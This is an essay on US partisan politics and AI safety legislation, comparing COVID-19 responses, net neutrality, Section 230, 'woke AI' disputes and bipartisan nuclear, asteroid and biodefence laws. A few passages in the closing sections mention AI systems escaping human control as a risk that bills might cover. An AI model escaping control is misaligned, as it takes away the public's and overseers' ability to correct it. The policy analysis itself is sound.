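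Before all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. From April to December 2021 it was 7.7 points higher, with deaths 25.8% above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1% above it among Democrats. The gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates.

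The timing suggests that differences in vaccination caused the gap, but the data did not include cause of death or whether each person was vaccinated. The gap came mainly from Ohio and was not statistically significant in Florida, so it would be wrong to apply the figure to the whole country. Wallace and colleagues also could not rule out differences in health insurance or existing illness, though these would have to explain why the gap appeared only after vaccines did.

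### Vaccine attitudes in 2026

Republicans' doubts about COVID vaccines have since spread to childhood vaccination, but unevenly. The table combines three polls from 2026. The first two rows come from Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026). The third comes from a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, reported by Erzen in *29% of MAHA Parents Say MMR Vaccine Risks Outweigh Benefits*, a newsletter article from the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense. The last comes from WWNR Radio's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026).

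| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for diseases such as measles are safe for children | Reuters/Ipsos, February | 92% | 81% |
| Schools should require vaccination | Reuters/Ipsos, February | about 90% | about 67% |
| Confident that COVID vaccines are safe for children | KFF, September | 77% | 21% |
| Childhood vaccination is extremely important | Gallup, October | about 67% | 27% |

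Most Republicans still think the older vaccines are safe, and the Reuters/Ipsos figures on safety have hardly changed since 2020. But many no longer treat vaccination as a priority. In 2001, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans told Gallup that vaccination was extremely important. In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Republicans agreed that children get too many vaccines they don't need.

Federal policy has moved the same way. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of diseases its childhood vaccine schedule targets from 17 to 11. In August Trump signed an order calling for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots in place of the combined one, a change KFF (2026) discusses in its autumn poll. Trump launched Operation Warp Speed, but his government now recommends fewer vaccines. In November the United States lost the measles elimination status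 it had held since 2000.

### Canada in the same spring

For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets that 292 members of Canada's federal parliament sent between 1 January and 28 March 2020. They read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. None of these tweets, from any party, played down the virus or spread false information about it, and members of the three main parties promoted social distancing to about the same extent.

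The public agreed as well. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative share of the vote was not significantly related to how often people searched Google for "coronavirus". In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they practiced social distancing, after the researchers controlled for ideology and personal characteristics. Ideology had a small effect. On a 0-to-1 scale of perceived seriousness, consistently left-wing people scored 0.87 and consistently right-wing people scored 0.71.

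Merkley and colleagues warned that the consensus might erode as economic costs grew, and it did. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau campaigned on vaccine mandates in the 2021 election. In early 2022, truck drivers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa for about three weeks to protest the mandates, and several Conservative members of parliament encouraged them. Parliament then approved Trudeau's use of emergency powers by 185 to 151, with the Conservatives opposed. The split came almost two years later than in the United States.

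The clearest difference between Canada and the United States in the first months was what leaders said. No major Canadian party leader dismissed the danger or attacked the restrictions. Trump did both, in an election year when he was campaigning on the economy. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, also played down the virus, and *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave him more votes. But Britain's Conservative government, also right-wing, ordered a national lockdown in March 2020 with support from the Labour opposition.

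American voters may not be unusually partisan in how they respond to signals from political leaders. Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested 12,955 people in seven countries for *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies* and concluded that the United States was not an outlier. People supported a policy more when it came from nonpartisan experts or a coalition of both parties. Comparing the United States with Canada can't isolate the effect of leaders, because the countries differ in many other ways, including their health systems. But the comparison does suggest that an early split was avoidable.

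### Lessons for an AI emergency

Congress cooperated in March 2020 mostly on spending money, which required little of anyone at the time. An AI disaster might lead to a similarly brief period of cooperation, but advocates could use it only if they already had a bill with sponsors from both parties. They shouldn't count on a disaster to bring the parties together, since the AI incidents of 2026 did not.

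People who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. In March 2020, Republicans preferred closing borders and Democrats preferred expanding public benefits. After an AI disaster, Republicans might propose measures against China and Democrats might propose a new regulator or a pause, and each party could see the other's proposal as opportunism.

Flores and colleagues found that expert spokespeople offer some protection against partisan division, but experts can lose their reputation for neutrality. In March 2020, 85% of Americans trusted the CDC to give reliable information about the coronavirus. In January 2026, 47% trusted it on vaccines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public trust in CDC wanes in wake of vaccine schedule changes*. Republicans' trust had fallen by more than half since 2020. Democrats' trust then dropped from 64% to 55% in a few months under Trump's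 health officials. A federal body that tests AI models could lose public trust in the same way if each new president changed its conclusions.

Republicans can also turn against an AI policy that began in their own party. Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies calls for external auditors. If a Democratic president later made those audits compulsory, Republicans who had praised the accord might well oppose them.

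A good objection to this comparison is that COVID rules disrupted daily life by closing churches, schools and restaurants and requiring people to wear masks. A law that required a handful of companies to test their models would change almost nobody's day. Voters would have no equivalent of a mask to wear or refuse in public, so they would have fewer occasions to show which side they were on.

The reply is right about audits, but the timing of the split weakens it. Members of Congress were already sending different messages in February, before any state had told people to stay at home, and Gadarian and colleagues found the gap among voters when the first orders were only days old. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* also reports a survey of 6,383 adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than the loss of a job or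 wages did.

The reply also doesn't apply to every AI policy. Limits on automation could protect some workers but raise costs for their employers and customers. Limits on use, such as age checks for chatbots, would affect adults who had done nothing wrong. An emergency shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, could take away a system that millions of people and businesses relied on, and they might blame the government more than the company. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring developers to keep an older, tested model available as a replacement.

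## Net neutrality, Section 230 and content moderation

Voters ended up divided over climate change and COVID-19 along much the same lines as their politicians. But politicians split over net neutrality even though voters in both parties agreed on it. Both parties attack Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, but they want opposite changes to it. An argument over content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or hide, turned into a charge of censorship that Republicans have since made against AI safety work.

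### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access, such as Comcast and Verizon, should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking a website, slowing it down or charging its owner for faster delivery. Supporters worry that a cable company would otherwise favour its own video service over a competitor's. Opponents say the rules discourage investment in networks and address a problem that hardly exists.

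Support for net neutrality at first crossed party lines. *The Net Neutrality Debate in the United States* (Hart, 2011) describes a 2006 coalition that included Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Christian Coalition of America and the Gun Owners of America. The Christian Coalition's president warned that a cable company run by supporters of abortion rights could slow an anti-abortion website. Even so, only 11 House Republicans voted for net neutrality rules that June. Hart argues that opposing the rules fitted Republicans' existing view that government regulation is bad and markets are good. Telephone company executives also donated mainly to Republicans. In 2008 the Democrats put net neutrality in their platform, and Christianity Today reported that 12 conservative groups had begun to lobby against it.

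An actual abuse brought some agreement between the parties. In 2007 Comcast secretly interfered with its customers' file sharing, and the next year Kevin Martin, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), voted with two Democrats to stop it. But Hart found that the parties were as far apart as before when President Obama's chairman proposed broader rules in 2009.

No more than three of the FCC's five members can belong to one party. The president chooses the chair, so the majority usually changes when the presidency changes parties. The table lists the FCC's decisions and the main votes in Congress, using figures from Hart, Good Morning America's *FCC votes to repeal net neutrality rules* (2017), Segarra's *Senate Votes to Halt the Repeal of Net Neutrality Rules* (2018), Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes Democrats’ Net Neutrality Measure on Almost-Completely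 Partisan Lines* (2019) and the FCC (2024).

| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | House | Rejected net neutrality rules | 152–269 (11 Republicans in favour) |
| February 2015 | FCC | Adopted strong rules | 3–2, on party lines |
| December 2017 | FCC | Repealed them | 3–2, on party lines |
| May 2018 | Senate | Voted to undo the repeal | 52–47 (3 Republicans in favour) |
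| April 2019 | House | Voted to restore the rules | 232–190 (1 Republican in favour) |
| April 2024 | FCC | Restored them | 3–2, on party lines |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court | Struck them down | 3–0 |

The House never took up the Senate's 2018 measure. The next year Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, called the House bill "dead on arrival" (Arbel 2019, *House passes bill to restore 'net neutrality' rules*).

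Most voters in both parties wanted the rules throughout. *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*, a survey of 1,077 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found days before the 2017 repeal that 75% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats opposed it. In March 2018, after the FCC had spent months defending its decision, the group's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* found that opposition among Republicans had risen to 82%.

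The researchers gave respondents a short briefing, checked by experts on both sides, and asked them to weigh arguments for and against. In 2018, 57% of Republicans found the main argument for repeal convincing, but only 17% favoured repeal after hearing the other side. The surveys therefore measure what voters think after the issue is explained to them, and few voters ever got such an explanation. Hart cites a 2006 poll in which hardly anyone had heard of net neutrality.

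In 2022, 65% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the net neutrality rules back, according to *Three-in-Four Voters Favor Reinstating Net Neutrality in Public Consultation Survey*. The gap between the parties had grown from 8 points to 17. The pollsters suggest that people tend to prefer whatever rule is in force, which might explain the lower overall support. Republicans may also have begun to follow their party.

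Republican politicians could ignore these majorities because few people voted on the issue. In November 2014 Senator Ted Cruz called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet". Conservatives left thousands of Facebook comments attacking him, according to IVN's *Why Is Obama Talking about Net Neutrality?* (2014). He kept his position, and Texas re-elected him four years later. The majorities who favour AI regulation in polls could be as easy to ignore. AI probably matters more to voters, though. It's unlikely that as many Republicans ever voted with net neutrality in mind as cited AI and data centres in the 2026 exit poll.

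Congress also never settled net neutrality in a statute, so the FCC had to rely on a 1934 communications law that Congress had updated in 1996, when few homes had broadband. The rules depended on whether internet access counted as a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate like a telephone line, or an "information service", which it mostly can't. For years courts deferred to agencies when a law was ambiguous, so the same court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024. In the Sixth Circuit's *In re* (2025), three judges, all Republican appointees according to Law Dork, decided for themselves that broadband is an information service. Net neutrality advocates chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court (Law360's *In re*).

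State net neutrality laws stayed in force after the ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. If net neutrality advocates had given up the state laws in return for the FCC's rules, they might now have neither. The proposed deals on AI preemption would therefore be much safer if the federal law set out the duties itself instead of leaving them to an agency.

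### Section 230

Section 230 dates from 1996. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook, because the law does not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. A second provision protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the law together.

Both parties now attack Section 230, Democrats mostly because they think platforms leave too much up and Republicans because they think platforms take too much down. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. In July 2021 President Biden said of Facebook and vaccine falsehoods, "They're killing people", and his administration announced a review of the law (Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*). The First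 Amendment prevents politicians from regulating most online speech directly. Many therefore use the threat of reform to push platforms towards stricter or looser moderation, according to *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021) from ITIF, a technology think tank.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* finds the same division in the bills, some of which would encourage platforms to remove harmful material while others would discourage it. Compromise is difficult because a platform can't remove both more vaccine falsehoods and fewer. Members of both parties can agree to repeal Section 230 because they don't have to agree on a replacement. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, have a repeal bill with ten co-sponsors from the Judiciary Committee. But at a Senate hearing in March 2026, even Cruz, who once called for repeal, worried that it would lead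 platforms to censor more. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, found almost no sign of consensus on any smaller change, nearly eight years after Congress last amended the law.

That last amendment was the 2018 law known as FOSTA, which lets states prosecute, and victims sue, websites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The House passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Lawmakers were targeting the classified advertising site Backpage.com. Senate investigators had reported that Backpage edited advertisements to hide signs that the people for sale were children, and a federal appeals court had ruled that Section 230 prevented victims from suing it. Neither party had supporters who would defend the advertisements, so Democrats and Republicans wanted the same thing from the company. The internet industry's main trade association also dropped its opposition after senators narrowed their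 bill.

FOSTA passed easily, but it was not a good law. Federal agents seized Backpage days before Trump signed it, and prosecutors brought that case under older laws. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once. Sex workers complained that websites had closed the pages they used to screen out dangerous clients.

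The 2025 Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, passed for similar reasons. Broader bills on children's online safety were still pending in mid-November 2026 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Anger at an industry therefore seems to produce a law only when both parties want the company to do the same thing. AI safety advocates who work with critics of Big Tech in both parties could check whether each bill meets this condition. Requirements for incident reports and independent audits meet it fairly well, because a Republican who distrusts Google and a Democrat who distrusts Elon Musk would both want to know about a dangerous failure. The parties would not agree on a rule about how chatbots should discuss elections or gender.

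Liability is a harder case. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230, and Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly. Brad Carson, the AI safety advocate who told senators in March 2026 not to repeat the mistake of Section 230 with AI, thinks AI companies may not have the protection anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026), he argued that a chatbot generates its own output instead of hosting someone else's post.

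### From disinformation research to "woke AI"

Disinformation research began with support from both parties. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, commissioned outside researchers to study Russian accounts on social media. Researchers later turned from foreign propaganda to what Americans were saying. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. The platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links the partnership sent them. Most of the widely shared false claims that year favoured Trump, so even a neutral rule would have affected more Republican posts than Democratic ones.

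Several decisions by the companies and the government made Republicans more suspicious. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a decision its chief executive later called a mistake. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In 2022 the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board and abandoned it within months. After Republicans won the House that year, they set up a subcommittee that subpoenaed the researchers' records. Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024, after the lawsuits and subpoenas cost it a lot of money.

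Meanwhile, Republican states tried to control moderation by law. Florida's 2021 law threatened platforms with fines of $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice and another trade association sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld Texas's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the lower courts to examine the laws more thoroughly. A majority also wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in a feed as expression, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its own idea of balance.

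A few days earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court had rejected a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor. It ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the removals they complained about. It did not decide whether officials had gone too far, and Republicans continued to say they had.

The charge reached AI in early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders. Google apologised and stopped the model from generating images of people. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but companies can still sell other models to the public. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The administration's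 AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's main work, testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, continued under the new name.

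### Whether AI safety can stay out of the quarrel

Advocates of a narrow mission see the renaming as evidence that the dispute over censorship spreads to related issues. The Biden administration had used "safety" to cover both bias and catastrophe, and conservative critics objected to the combination. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws in general. Its example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, might force models to produce false results. The administration thus used a law against bias in hiring software to argue for overriding state laws on frontier AI as well.

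Partisan conflict is also likely because developers use much the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent as they do to stop it from insulting an ethnic group. In both cases they train it to refuse and add filters. A regulator with power over a model's refusals in general would also have power over how it handles political topics, and each party would have to consider how the other might use that power. Rules on what a model may say are also more open to First Amendment challenges than rules on testing or on the security of the model itself.

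Other people think the harms are inseparable. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued in *Science* in 2023 that AI safety can't be purely technical, because the danger also depends on the institutions that build and use the systems. A company that releases a biased model without proper testing may do the same with a dangerous one, and an audit could catch both. Civil rights groups and unions also supply much of the movement's political strength, and they have little reason to lobby for a law that ignores the people AI already harms.

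They can also argue that keeping the subjects apart gives no protection. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic, whose public warnings are mostly about catastrophic risk, of trying to bring in "woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. The Safety Institute had concentrated on national security and was renamed anyway.

This last point is the strongest part of the reply, but what happened to the institute supports both sides. The administration dropped "safety" from its name, probably because of what the word had come to mean, but kept the testing because Republicans wanted it. If the institute had mainly done bias audits, the administration would very likely have closed it, as it closed other federal programmes on misinformation and diversity.

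Advocates who care about both kinds of harm can address them in separate bills. A bill on catastrophic risk could define the harms it covers, such as mass casualties or the loss of control over a system, and state that it gives the government no power over the political content of a model's output. Republican opponents might still call the bill censorship, but they would have to explain how a bill with those limits restricts speech.

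## Nuclear, asteroid and biological risks that kept support from both parties

Congress has usually acted with large majorities from both parties on several dangers to everyone, including asteroids, biological attack and the spread of nuclear weapons. But the parties fought over nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran, and in 2023 Congress let parts of its main pandemic law lapse. Advocates who want a separate bill on catastrophic risk often assume that a danger to everyone will stay out of party politics, and this record only partly supports them.

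| Year | Measure | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 83–15 | no vote |
| 1991 | Nunn–Lugar programme | 86–8 | no recorded vote |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (rejected) | 48–51 | no vote |
| 2004 | Project BioShield | 99–0 | 414–2 |
| 2010 | New START treaty | 71–26 | no vote |
| 2015 | Iran nuclear agreement | 58–42 to end debate on rejecting it (60 needed) | 162–269 on approving it |
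| 2019 | Renewal of the pandemic preparedness act | no recorded vote | 401–17 on an early version |
| 2022 | Defence bill containing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 83–11 | 350–80 |

Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the House has no say on them.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force, bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed it in 1968. In his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969), Richard Nixon explained that he had opposed ratification the previous autumn because the Soviet Union had just invaded Czechoslovakia. He now asked the Senate to act promptly, and five weeks later it approved the treaty by 83 to 15, according to Voteview's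 *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*. A Republican president had completed a Democratic president's treaty, so neither party could easily disown it.

The Nunn–Lugar programme began in the autumn of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and four of its republics were about to inherit its nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Les Aspin first tried to redirect $1 billion of the defence budget to help the Soviets. They dropped the plan in November because colleagues feared that voters would see it as foreign aid during a recession.

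Nunn then turned to Richard Lugar, a senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. Lugar traced his interest to the 1986 Geneva arms talks, which the Senate had followed with a delegation from both parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016). The two men narrowed the proposal to securing and destroying weapons, cut the sum to about $400 million, and took it from money that Congress had already given the Pentagon. They also invited senators from both parties to a breakfast with researchers who had just studied the risk of loose Soviet weapons. The Senate passed the measure days later, on 25 November, with eight senators opposed, all of them Republicans.

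Each sponsor could vouch for the plan to colleagues who distrusted the other party, and both kept defending it for years. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996, and the programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads. Critics argued that American money let Russia spend its own on new weapons, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the programme wasteful and dangerous. Russia ended most of the cooperation by 2014, but the Pentagon still runs the programme in other countries, where it also works on dangerous pathogens.

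New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, was harder to pass. Almost every former Republican secretary of state and defence backed it, as did the military leadership, and few people expected a fight when President Obama signed it in April 2010, according to Brookings. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican who had led the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999, tried to delay a vote. Republicans then gained six Senate seats in the midterms, and a Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". The administration promised $84 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, according to Physics Today. Thirteen Republicans, including Lugar, defied their leaders and voted for the treaty, as Butler (2010) reported in *Senate ratifies nuke pact, delivering win to Obama*.

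Clinton had been less willing to bargain over the test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported critics' complaints that the White House had lobbied too little and had not taken Republican objections seriously.

Republicans and Democrats had cooperated on Iran for years before the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2011 the Senate voted 100 to 0 for sanctions on Iran's central bank. In the 2015 agreement, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and allow international inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty, so he needed only enough Democrats to stop Congress from rejecting it. No Republican senator supported it, and four Democrats opposed it. Forty-seven Republican senators had already written to Iran's leaders to warn that the next president could revoke it, which Trump did in 2018.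 In June 2025 he ordered air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

New START required expensive concessions to Republicans and stayed in force for 15 years. Obama made no comparable bargain with them over the Iran nuclear deal, and the United States left it after less than three years. The cases also differ in that Republicans objected to the substance of the Iran deal, including the expiry dates on its main limits, and Israel's prime minister campaigned against it in Congress.

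New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a vote in Congress. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, though Vladimir Putin later offered to extend the limits. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refused to join until the United States and Russia cut their larger arsenals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes two Democratic senators calling the expiry dangerous and Secretary of State Marco Rubio defending it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two governments were not holding talks, and DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported no change at the end of September.

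### Asteroids

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. In 2005 Congress extended the task to 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes planetary defence as one of the few subjects with long-standing support from both parties.

But the 2005 law came with no money. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) shows that NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search for the next five years, less than its headquarters spent on travel. The budget reached $20 million in 2012 and about $150 million in 2019. Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that lobbies for space exploration, doubts that better arguments explain the growth, because the case for the search had not changed. The first increases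 came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. Congress later funded the DART mission before NASA had formally requested it, probably because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new spacecraft to build.

In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost $324.5 million. That year Congress gave planetary defence $55 million more than NASA had asked for, according to Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022).

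NASA has still found only about half as many of the 140-metre asteroids as the 2005 law required, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. Its planetary defence office has one full-time federal employee. The NEO Surveyor space telescope, due for launch in 2028, should finish the search after 10 to 12 years of operation.

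Trump's budget office tried to cut NASA's science budget by almost half for 2026. Congress rejected nearly all the cuts in January, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, and gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The White House then proposed a 46% cut for 2027. A House committee approved a smaller cut of 17% on a party-line vote, while a Senate committee proposed an increase, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. The House committee's vote covered a whole spending bill, so it is weak evidence of what either party thinks of asteroids, but it does show that planetary defence can suffer in a party dispute about something else.

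### Biological threats

Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments for anthrax, smallpox and similar threats. Private companies would otherwise have had little reason to develop drugs that might never be needed. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of public health emergencies, created an assistant secretary to lead the work, and supported the national stockpile of medicines and BARDA, an agency that pays for new vaccines and drugs (ASPR's *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026)).

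Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019. A Senate committee had approved a version of the 2019 renewal by 22 to 1, according to Pink Sheet's *Biodefense Bill Moving In Senate; Still Debate Over Best Approach For Flu*. Outside government, Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator, and Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first homeland security secretary, set up what became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2014. The commission called for a national biodefence strategy. Congress required one in 2016, Trump published it in 2018, and Biden published his own in 2022.

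COVID-19 had made vaccination a party issue by the time many of the act's provisions expired in September 2023. Conservative House members objected to the renewal. One of them, Chip Roy of Texas, worried that extending the programmes would help the government promote vaccines, according to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023). The parties also disagreed about how to address drug shortages, and government funding deadlines took up much of the time, Axios (2024) reported. Richard Burr, the Republican senator who had sponsored the original act, had retired in January 2023.

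Congress has kept several programmes going with temporary extensions. In February 2026 Representatives Neal Dunn, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the Great American AI Act draft, were working on a full renewal (GHTC, 2026). A month later many of the programmes' legal authorities still depended on spending bills (Reiling, 2026).

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

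In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed that the government assess every danger that could seriously damage or destroy human civilisation. Their bill required the president to set up a committee drawn from about twenty agencies, report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that, and write a plan for feeding and protecting the population in a catastrophe. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to test the plan in a national exercise.

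The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) mentions AI alongside pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and weapons of mass destruction. It describes the danger from AI as people abusing the technology, not as AI escaping human control. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, with Josh Hawley among the Republicans present. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, later became co-sponsors. In October the sponsors offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022), and Congress passed it that December as part of the final act.

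This is a direct precedent for treating AI as one of several dangers to everyone, and it caused hardly any controversy. The bill was also very cheap. The committee found that it would have no regulatory impact and placed no obligations on private companies. RAND, a research institute, wrote the first assessment, which devoted a chapter to AI. The government published it in October 2024, and the next is not due for about a decade. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Peters leaves in January 2027.

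### What the durable cases have in common

The table shows how far each case met the conditions that might explain lasting agreement. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Few voters followed it | Foreign or natural threat | Mostly spending or planning | Few domestic losers | Sponsors from both parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support lasted |
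| Asteroid search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support lasted, with little money at first |
| Pandemic act, to 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Renewed twice |
| Pandemic act, from 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly lapsed |
| 2022 catastrophic risk act | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| New START | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Passed after concessions, then expired |
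| Iran agreement | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Split the parties |

A foreign or natural threat can't be enough to keep both parties' support, because the Iran agreement, which split them, dealt with a foreign threat. The involvement of expert agencies doesn't explain the difference either, since the military backed New START and the Energy Department's nuclear scientists helped negotiate the Iran deal.

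The pandemic act is the most informative comparison because its politics changed a lot while the law changed little. After 2020 voters cared about the subject, and many Republicans associated it with vaccine mandates. Low public attention therefore seems to help a good deal in keeping support from both parties. It also helped when no president could claim the measure as a personal victory. Voters associated both New START and the Iran agreement with Obama, but hardly any associated the asteroid search with a party.

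It isn't possible to say how much each condition contributes, because there are only a few cases and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, spending programmes attract less attention than rules do, partly because they create fewer losers.

### What AI safety can copy

The bipartisan sponsorship of Nunn-Lugar is the part that AI safety advocates can copy most easily. Several AI bills already have a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Nunn and Lugar were also senior members of the relevant committees, changed their proposal after the first version failed, and kept working on it after it became law. The AI equivalent would be a pair of senior senators who expect to stay in office for several more years. Lugar's career also shows the risk for the Republican partner, since he lost his 2012 primary to a challenger who attacked him for working with Democrats, including on New START.

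Some AI safety measures need funding, such as government testing of models, protection of developers' systems against foreign spies, and defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. These measures resemble Nunn–Lugar and BioShield, and few people would lose by them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body with technical staff, already tests models.

AI safety can't rely on getting little public attention, as these issues did, because AI is already prominent in national campaigns. It also lacks a clearly foreign threat. Terrorists or hostile states could misuse AI, but the systems most likely to escape control are in American companies' data centres. Nunn and Lugar could point to the nuclear weapons of a collapsing Soviet Union, whereas opponents of AI rules cite competition with China as a reason not to act.

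The most important difference between AI and these risks is that an AI safety law would regulate some of the richest companies in the country. No company spent money to defeat the asteroid search, and drug makers stood to profit from BioShield. AI companies and their investors have already paid for campaigns against politicians who want to regulate them.

Two security laws imposed rules on laboratories and chemical plants inside the United States. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress voted 98 to 0 in the Senate and 425 to 1 in the House to require laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government. But many of these laboratories belonged to universities or the government, and none had the AI industry's political influence. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required chemical plants to protect substances that terrorists might steal or blow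 up. The chemical industry supported renewing the programme, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to do so. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the renewal quickly in the Senate, and the programme lapsed within days.

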